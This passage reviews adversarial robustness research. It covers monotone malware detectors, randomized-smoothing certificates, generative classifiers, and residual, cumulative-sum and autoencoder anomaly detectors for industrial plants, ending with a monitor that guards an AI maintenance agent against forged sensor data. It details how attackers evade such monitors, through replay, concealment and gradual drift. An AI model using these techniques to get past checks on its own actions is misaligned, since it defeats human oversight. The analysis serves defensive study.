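If an attacker adds a set of features A, the new value in position j is the larger of rⱼ(E) and rⱼ(A), so it can't fall. Since the final weights aren't negative, the score can't fall either. MalSets can still combine several pieces of evidence, because different strings can supply the maximum in different positions.

Maximum pooling alone doesn't guarantee that the score can't fall when evidence is added. When the final stage could use negative weights, a white-box attack evaded the detector 96.5% of the time by raising values that this stage treated as signs of a benign app. In a detector that had this guarantee, replacing the maximum with a sum of non-negative values preserved it and lowered the F1 score only from 38.4% to 36.3%.

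Most earlier detectors use only a fixed list of features chosen during training. In the test data, 85% of the distinct strings had never appeared in the training year, and a list of 10,000 features covered only 27% of a typical app's strings. This is especially harmful for a monotone detector, which must score a benign app at least as high as a malicious one if the benign app contains all of the malicious app's recognized features. Herzog and colleagues report that this problem affected 32% of the malware with the 10,000-feature list and 3% with every string included.

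They tested the detectors on 224,965 apps from Google Play, about a tenth of them malware. They trained the detectors on apps from 2021, updated each one monthly with 400 newly labelled apps, and measured the results over the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024.

The five kinds of attack inserted up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps into each malicious app. Two attacks chose the pieces at random, two used the detector's scores, and one was the white-box attack by Pierazzi and colleagues. The researchers used earlier measurements of how each piece changes an app's features, without rebuilding the apps.

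The next table compares F1 scores without an attack and during an attack in which disguised apps could enter the monthly retraining data. The last column gives the success rate of the white-box attack when that data contained no disguised apps.

| Detector | F1 without attack | F1 under attack | White-box success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets | 38.4% | 38.4% | 0% |
| Same design, ordinary final stage | 48.1% | 36.7% | 96.5% |
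| DRMD, the best earlier detector | 43.6% | 32.3% | 100% |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5% | 17.4% | 100% |
| Monotone decision trees | 23.9% | 23.9% | 0% |

None of the five attacks evaded MalSets, as the proof requires, but this result covers only malware that MalSets detected before the attack. MalSets also misses a lot of malware. If its precision and detection rate were equal, its F1 score of 38.4% would mean it missed more than six in ten malicious apps and more than six in ten of its alarms were false. The abstract describes its performance as state of the art, but two of the twelve earlier detectors did better without an attack.

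How much the monotone final stage helps also depends on what the defender can learn from attacks. It lowered F1 by almost ten points when there was no attack, and raised it by less than two when the defender could retrain on disguised apps. In a harder test, the attacker also tried to make disguised apps look so clearly benign that analysts would not select them for labelling. The version with the ordinary final stage then scored 30.3%, while MalSets stayed at 38.4%.

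The text model may matter less than the design suggests. In the version with the ordinary final stage, a simple encoding based on short sequences of letters did slightly better than OpenAI's model. A monotone version with maximum pooling, no text model and a fixed list of 100,000 features reached 40.5%, higher than MalSets. That version was worse at identifying which of its verdicts were likely to be wrong, so MalSets may still be better for deciding which apps analysts should check.

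The guarantee doesn't cover deletion or obfuscation, which Herzog and colleagues acknowledge are feasible. For example, encrypting a suspicious web address removes the original string from the features, so the score may fall. Attacks that delete content have already worked against PDF detectors. An attacker can also easily forge an alarm by adding enough malicious features to a benign app, and no benign content in the app can offset them.

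### Certificates for small changes

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit can alter the verdict. For a monotone detector, the guarantee covers only added evidence, but in any amount. Randomized smoothing, a method from image recognition, gives a guarantee that limits the size of the change instead. The detector classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a majority vote. If a small change to the input can affect only a few votes, it can't reverse a large majority.

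Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, apply the method to the EMBER features. They divide the features into groups of about 50 and create 50 altered copies of each file's feature list. In each copy, they set a random fifth of the groups to zero, which they call ablation, and add random noise to a tenth of the remaining features. The certified limit is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

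where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of the majority's share of votes and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In their example, 90 of 100 copies receive the label "malicious" and σ is 0.3. They estimate p at 0.78, so R is about 0.23.

The certificate is supposed to cover every feature list E′ for which ‖E′ − E‖ < R. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so small changes to many features can together exceed R. With 50 copies and σ = 0.3, even a unanimous vote gives an R of at most about 0.3.

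That is a very small change. Adding one section to a Windows program raises its section count by 1, which exceeds the limit unless the features have been rescaled, and the paper doesn't mention rescaling. A certificate on features covers a change to a real file only if all the resulting feature changes, including incidental ones, stay within R, so it doesn't cover every edit that keeps the malware working.

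The formula also assumes noise on every feature, but this method adds none to most features. Suppose a classifier flags a file if one feature exceeds 0.5, and that feature's value is 0.51. The method sets the feature to zero in 20% of copies, adds noise to it in 8% and leaves it alone in 72%. The classifier then labels about 76% of copies "malicious", so with enough copies the formula gives a limit of about 0.21. But lowering the feature by only 0.02 changes the label of the 72% of copies in which the feature was left alone, which reverses the majority. The stated certificate is therefore invalid for this method, even for changes to the features alone.

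The experiments don't show better protection against real edits either. Giri and colleagues used a program that rewrites malware's instructions without changing what the malware does. The rewriting barely changed the features, so the ordinary classifier still detected 99.80% of the rewritten files and the smoothed one 99.86%. The smoothed classifier had a clear advantage only after the researchers added artificial noise to the features, similar to the noise it had trained on.

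A certificate can instead apply to the bytes of the file. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, make copies of a file by randomly deleting most of its bytes. Let q be the probability of deleting each byte, and suppose the attacker changes r bytes. With probability qʳ, the random deletion removes all the bytes affected by the change, and the altered file yields the same copies as the original. The share of copies labelled malicious, m, can therefore fall by at most 1 − qʳ, and the majority holds as long as

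m − (1 − qʳ) ≥ 1/2

With q at 99.5%, even a unanimous vote can certify changes to at most 138 bytes. In tests, the median certified change was 137 bytes, or about 0.06% of the file, and accuracy on unmodified files fell from 98.9% to 96.5%. Lowering the share of votes needed for an alarm raised the median for malware to as much as 582 bytes. The guarantee holds only with high probability, because the detector estimates m from a sample of copies.

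This certificate covers real changes to a file, including the deletions that a monotone detector's guarantee leaves out. But attackers can often change far more than a few hundred bytes. Four of the six published attacks that Huang and colleagues tested changed files well beyond the certified limit, although smoothing still reduced the success of some of them.

Smoothing did poorly in *EXE-Bench*, a later comparison of 30 Windows malware detectors by Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026). The attacks ranged from small edits to the addition of megabytes of content. On a robustness scale from 0 to 1, MalConv, the neural network that Huang and colleagues had used, scored 0.18 without random deletion and 0.14 with it. The best detector, a set of decision trees using the EMBER features, scored 0.80 and had no certificate. The comparison should have favoured the smoothed detectors, because the researchers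 reused attacks designed against other models.

Judging by the published speed scores, random deletion also slowed MalConv from 0.02 seconds per file to about 1.7 seconds on an ordinary processor. Speed counted for a quarter of the overall score, which partly explains the low rankings. When Ponte and colleagues left speed out of the score, another detector with random deletion rose from 22nd place to fourth.

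## Checking observations against a model of the cause

A detector can propose a cause, predict its effects, and compare them with the readings, instead of inferring the cause directly from the readings. It then rejects readings that no cause explains. This can expose an attacker who changes only some of the effects. For example, if a flow sensor shows water entering a sealed tank but the level sensor shows no change, at least one of the readings must be wrong.

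### Searching for a cause that fits

Kilbertus and colleagues state the idea as a proposition. Suppose there are finitely many possible causes and the mechanism φ is known and deterministic, so a cause c always produces the same effect φ(c). Then, for any observed effect E, a program can determine whether E has a cause and, if so, find one.

The proof is a program that goes through the causes one at a time, computes φ(c) for each cause c, and checks whether it equals E. Because the list of causes is finite, the program either finds a match or reaches the end, in which case E has no cause. The program never has to invert the mechanism, and inversion can be unstable.

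Kilbertus and colleagues imagine a program that classifies a photo by rendering every object in a large library from every angle until one rendering reproduces the photo. They conclude that this program can't be fooled, because no rendering of a teapot will look like a cat with a little noise added. If someone has altered the photo so much that nothing matches, the program gives it no label.

This conclusion requires a further assumption, because the proposition guarantees only *a* cause, which may not be the real one. If a malicious program and a harmless one produce exactly the same effects, both match and the search can't tell which one ran. Kilbertus and colleagues assume that each effect has a unique solution, but an attacker may be trying to violate that assumption. For example, an attacker could replay readings recorded during permitted inference while the GPU trains a model, so that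 the readings match a harmless cause.

The search can also take too long. If a cause consists of 40 yes-or-no properties, there are about a trillion possibilities, and a computer that simulates a million per second needs about 13 days to try them all. With 60 properties, it needs about 36,000 years. Kilbertus and colleagues suggest using an ordinary classifier to propose likely causes and the forward model to check them. If an attacker fools the classifier, a complete search only takes longer, but a search that stops early may miss the real cause.

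The method works well when scientists know the mechanism. Kilbertus and colleagues give the example of gravitational waves. Physicists inferred the masses and spins of two black holes by simulating hundreds of thousands of combinations and comparing the results with the recorded signal. But nobody has an equally good model of how every possible program affects a computer's power draw.

A model learned from data is only approximate, and real readings contain noise, so predictions rarely match exactly. The detector has to accept any reading that is close enough:

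reject E if ‖E − φ(c)‖ > τ for every cause c

An attacker can make any change that stays within the tolerance τ. The meter check on declared AI work has this weakness because honest work varies widely in how much energy it uses per operation.

### Analysis by synthesis

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, tested a forward model on handwritten digits. They trained ten networks, each of which learned to draw one digit from a short list of numbers, z, that describes details such as its shape. To classify an image E, the software searches for the list that makes each network's drawing most like the image. It tries 8,000 random lists per digit and refines the best in 50 steps. The score for digit c is

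max over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − E‖² / (2σ²) − penalty(z) ]

where G_c(z) is the drawing, σ sets how heavily differences count, and the penalty is larger for unusual lists. The digit with the highest score wins. If all ten scores are very low, the software reports low confidence in every digit.

The researchers compared this method, ABS, with an ordinary network and with one hardened against changes of up to 0.3 in each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives accuracy under the best of many attacks. "Total change" is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

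| Model | No attack | Total change up to 1.5 | Each pixel up to 0.3 | Up to 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Hardened network | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| ABS with pixels rounded to black or white | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

The hardened network did best against the kind of change it was trained on, but failed completely when the attacker could change 12 pixels freely. ABS resisted two of the three kinds of change without such training. Rounding the pixels helped it against the third, but an ordinary network with rounding also reached 64%, so most of that gain probably came from the rounding.

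The method also gives a guarantee. Suppose the best drawing of the correct digit is at distance d₁ from the image and the best drawing of any other digit is at distance d₂. An attack of size ε can increase d₁ by at most ε and reduce d₂ by at most ε. If we ignore the penalty, the verdict therefore can't change as long as

ε < (d₂ − d₁) / 2

With the penalty included, the guaranteed size averaged 0.69. The smallest successful attacks found had a median size of 2.3, so smaller attacks, between these two sizes, might also succeed. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that the search makes it hard to compute gradients, which many attacks rely on, and that this may have given ABS an unfair advantage. To compensate, they designed an attack specifically for ABS.

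The evidence that Kilbertus and colleagues cite for forward models includes several defences that replace an image with the closest one a generative model can produce, then pass the new image to an ordinary classifier. Schott and colleagues report that none of these defences proved effective, partly because the classifier is as easy to fool as before.

ABS did not work well on more complicated images. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, it was only 54% accurate even without an attack. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021) used a much better generative model. The resulting classifier was 95.04% accurate on unaltered photographs, close to the 95.42% of an ordinary network. But when an attacker could change each colour value by about 3% of its range, it misclassified all 216 test images. A hardened network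 kept at least 66% accuracy under comparable attacks.

Zimmermann and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Comparing images pixel by pixel may be a reasonable way to measure similarity for digits but a poor one for photographs, because two photographs that look alike can differ in many pixels. ABS also represented each digit as a short list of numbers, whereas the newer model's internal representation was as large as the image, which may have made it easier to attack.

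Other researchers have had better results with diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) proposed using one as a classifier, and *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) reported state-of-the-art robustness on CIFAR-10 for such a classifier. These results call for some caution because the models are random and their gradients take a lot of computation, so an attack may fail only because the tester couldn't run it properly. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that later evaluations found researchers had overestimated how much diffusion models help when they clean an image before classification.

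### Predicting a plant's sensor readings

In an industrial plant, engineers often know the mechanism from physics. The level of a water tank, for example, follows from the flow in and out:

next level = current level + (inflow − outflow) / area of the base

The hidden cause C is now an attack on the plant, and the effects E are its sensor readings. The model predicts the readings for a plant that nobody is attacking, so the defender needs no examples of attacks. At each step k, software subtracts the prediction Êₖ from the measurement Eₖ to get the residual:

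rₖ = Eₖ − Êₖ

The simplest test raises an alarm when a single residual is too large. A cumulative-sum test instead adds up small deviations:

Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + |rₖ| − b)

The sum S starts at zero. In normal operation, the allowance b is slightly larger than the average residual, so S stays near zero. If S exceeds the threshold τ, the software raises an alarm and resets S.

Suppose b is 0.5 cm and τ is 3 cm, and that someone starts to falsify a tank's level at the third reading:

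| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of residual (cm) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Sum after the reading (cm) | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 |

The alarm sounds at the seventh reading. A test that applied a 2 cm threshold to each residual separately would never have raised an alarm.

### Limiting the damage from a hidden attack

An attacker who knows the model and the threshold can stay below both alarms. The detection rate for such an attacker is zero by definition, so *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo et al., 2016) measures how much damage the attacker can do. It compares the largest deviation an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time with the average time between false alarms.

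In the tank example, suppose the model predicts each level from the previously reported level. Each residual then adds to the gap between the real level and the reported one. After n readings, the sum S is at least the total of the residuals' sizes minus n × b, and S can't exceed τ without an alarm. The gap is therefore at most

τ + n × b

An attacker who stays undetected for 60 readings can hide at most 3 + 60 × 0.5 = 33 cm. With the test that checks each reading separately, the attacker could hide 2 cm every time, or 120 cm in total.

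The researchers tested this with 20 undetected attacks, averaging 40 minutes each, on a room-sized water treatment plant. The controller closes a tank's inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 m, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m, so to cause a spill, an attacker has to make the reported level 0.3 m lower than the real one. With the single-reading test, the attacker could spill water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were frequent. A cumulative-sum test set to give one false alarm every 170 minutes prevented spills.

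That false-alarm rate is a rough estimate, because it comes from an eight-hour run, which would contain only about three false alarms. At that rate, operators of a large plant with 100 independent alarms of this kind would have to deal with a false one about every two minutes.

In another part of the plant, the attacker tried to damage the equipment by making the water more acidic than pH 5. A simple linear model with a cumulative-sum test had caught all the researchers' first attacks, including several random ones. But when the attacker adapted to the detector, the pH fell below 5 in under three minutes, even with a more detailed linear model. With the best nonlinear model, it took more than five minutes. Urbina and colleagues acknowledge that no model they tested could prevent this indefinitely. The alarm limits how fast an attacker can do harm, which is most useful when someone is likely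 to notice the problem by other means or the attack has to end soon.

How much an attacker can do without being detected also depends on the rest of the system. In tests on data from a large American water utility, modeling two closely related signals together limited an attacker who controlled only one of them more than modeling each separately. In a simulated power grid, the attacker controlled the equipment that adjusts the frequency but not the sensor that measures it. A controller that responds to accumulated error eventually cancelled the attack, although the frequency could deviate a lot before then.

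An attacker who controls every sensor and every piece of equipment can drive the plant into any state while sending false readings that match the model exactly. The residual then stays at zero, so the alarm does not go off.

### Satisfying a learned model of the plant

Many plants are too complicated to describe with a few equations, so some detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal sensor readings. The network reproduces unfamiliar combinations of readings badly, so the detector raises an alarm when the average squared difference between the network's input and output is too large.

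*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) tests whether an attacker who is already disrupting a water system can hide the disruption by changing the sensor readings. It uses data from a simulated network with 43 sensors and a real test facility with 82. The table gives the detection rate when the attacker could change every reading.

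| Readings sent to the detector | Simulated network | Real facility |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 60% | 68% |
| Replayed from an earlier normal day | 0% | 7% |
| Adjusted using full knowledge of the detector | 14% | 7% |
| Adjusted by a network trained on normal readings | 14% | 31% |

Replay worked best and required no knowledge of the detector, but most attackers would control only some of the sensors. On the simulated network, replaying fewer than 40 of the 43 readings made detection more likely than sending the real ones, because the old readings contradicted the live ones and a forward model relies on such contradictions to detect attacks.

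An attacker can avoid contradictions by choosing false readings that fit the true ones. In the real facility, an attacker who knew the detector reduced the detection rate from 68% to 12% by changing 4 of the 82 readings. The attacker who trained a network on normal readings needed neither the detector nor the plant's equations, and the same method fooled two other types of neural network. This attacker reduced the detection rate to 24% with only 16 hours of normal readings for training and control of all the sensors.

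The team also ran five disruptions live in the facility. The detector caught four when the readings were unaltered and none when a simulated attacker changed them using either method.

Erba and colleagues measure whether the detector catches an attack, but not how much damage the hidden disruption does. The alarm threshold applies to the average error across all the sensors, which does not directly indicate how full a tank is. An attacker who keeps that average below the threshold may therefore be able to hide a very large disruption. The cumulative-sum alarm on a tank, by contrast, sets a limit in centimetres on the hidden change in the tank's level.

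### A physical limit on engine wear

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) compares learned defences with a check on a physical quantity. The system it describes protects an AI agent that orders maintenance for machines. A neural network reads recent sensor data from a jet engine and estimates how many operating cycles remain before the engine fails. The attacker attempts a forgery, slightly changing the sensor data to make a healthy engine appear close to failure without alerting the defence.

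ConfGuard relies on the fact that an engine's remaining life never rises without a repair and falls by at most one cycle for each cycle the engine runs. (The system caps estimates at 125 cycles, so a new engine's estimate can stay constant for a while.) The monitor takes the last 30 estimates it accepted, adjusts for the cycles that have passed since each one, and uses medians to calculate the range in which the next estimate should lie. If the new estimate is outside that range by more than a set tolerance, the monitor sends the case to a human.

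The researchers tested the defences on simulated data from 100 engines. In the fixed attack, they added the same pattern of changes to every set of readings, without adapting it to the defence. In the adaptive attack, the attacker knew the defence and looked for changes that would get past it. The last two columns show the share of healthy cases in which the attacker could trigger an order for immediate maintenance.

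| Defence | Clean cases sent to a human | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70.2% | not applicable |
| Estimator trained on attacked data | not applicable | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Alarm when the estimate is too uncertain | 5.0% | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| Alarm when sensor data look unusual | 1.9% | 0% | 50.4% |
| ConfGuard's physical check | 2.7% | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The alarm for unusual sensor data stopped the fixed attack completely and raised fewer false alarms than ConfGuard. But an adaptive attacker could evade it about half the time, and the median undetected change in the estimate was 54 cycles. The alarm's threshold limits only how unusual the sensor data can look, so data that look ordinary can still produce a badly wrong estimate.

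ConfGuard's threshold applies to the estimate itself. For an attacker who lowers the estimate,

largest hidden change = (true estimate − lowest expected estimate) + tolerance

where the "true estimate" is the one the network would have given without tampering. The tolerance was about 20 cycles, judging from the paper's calculation of how long an attack takes. The same calculation puts the point at which the agent orders immediate maintenance at an estimate of about 53 cycles. An engine with a lowest expected estimate of 100 could therefore appear to have 80 cycles left, which wouldn't trigger maintenance. Only healthy engines with a lowest expected estimate below about 73 are at risk. (The paper's formal rule for ordering maintenance implies a much lower trigger point, which doesn't fit its own results.)

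The 4.6% figure is the share of healthy cases in which the accepted range extends low enough to trigger maintenance. The researchers calculated it exactly instead of searching for attacks. They assumed an attacker who could shift the estimate by up to 65 cycles, so a real attacker with less control might do worse. The figures for the learned defences come from searches on 1,000 cases, and a better search might raise them.

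### What the bound assumes

The formula holds only if the attacker can't alter the monitor, the estimator, the thresholds or the stored history. The 4.6% figure also assumes that the attacker changes one set of readings after a history of unaltered ones. An attacker can instead lower the estimate a little each time. Each accepted estimate becomes part of the history, so the expected range falls too. Under this attack, the share of healthy cases that led to needless maintenance rose to 63.8%.

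The physical check still slows the attack, since an engine with the maximum estimate can't appear to need maintenance until at least the fourth altered reading. But as with the water tank, the check limits the rate of change. Arunkumar and colleagues tried updating the history only at inspections. With an inspection every 25 cycles, the patient attacker's success rate fell to 48.0%, but with one every 50 cycles it was 65.5%, because the old history no longer described the engine well. They also suggest treating a long series of accepted drops as a warning, similar to using a cumulative sum, but report no results for this method.

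The size of the bound also depends on the estimator. A noisy estimator requires a wider tolerance, which lets the attacker make larger changes without being caught. In simulated fleets, the one-time attacker succeeded in 28.5% of healthy cases with a noisy estimator and in 65.9% with one that detected wear only late. On real data from a metro train's air compressor, the success rate was 10.4%.

ConfGuard has a separate guarantee for false alarms: on average, it sends at most 5% of an untampered machine's cases to a human. It sets its tolerance using complete histories of undamaged sensor data, and the guarantee requires at least 19 such histories from machines like those it will monitor. The researchers had only two for the compressor, and ConfGuard sent 7.5% of the compressor's clean cases to a human.

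The more dangerous attack makes a failing engine look healthy. The researchers' first design only checked whether estimates stayed within a fixed range, and a one-time attacker could hide 15.1% of failing cases from it. Raising a failing engine's estimate moves it away from the bottom of the range, so the check couldn't detect the change. ConfGuard reduced the figure to zero by using each engine's history. The monitor made no difference against a patient attacker, who succeeded in 22.1% of failing cases, because small changes to the sensor data could raise the estimate only slightly.

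An attacker can also trigger the monitor on purpose. When the researchers designed sensor changes to violate the physical rule, ConfGuard sent 96.1% of cases to a human. The agent made almost no wrong decisions because it decided so few cases, and maintenance staff had to handle the rest. Arunkumar and colleagues suggest that an unusually high rate of referrals across a fleet could reveal the attack, but they haven't tested this.
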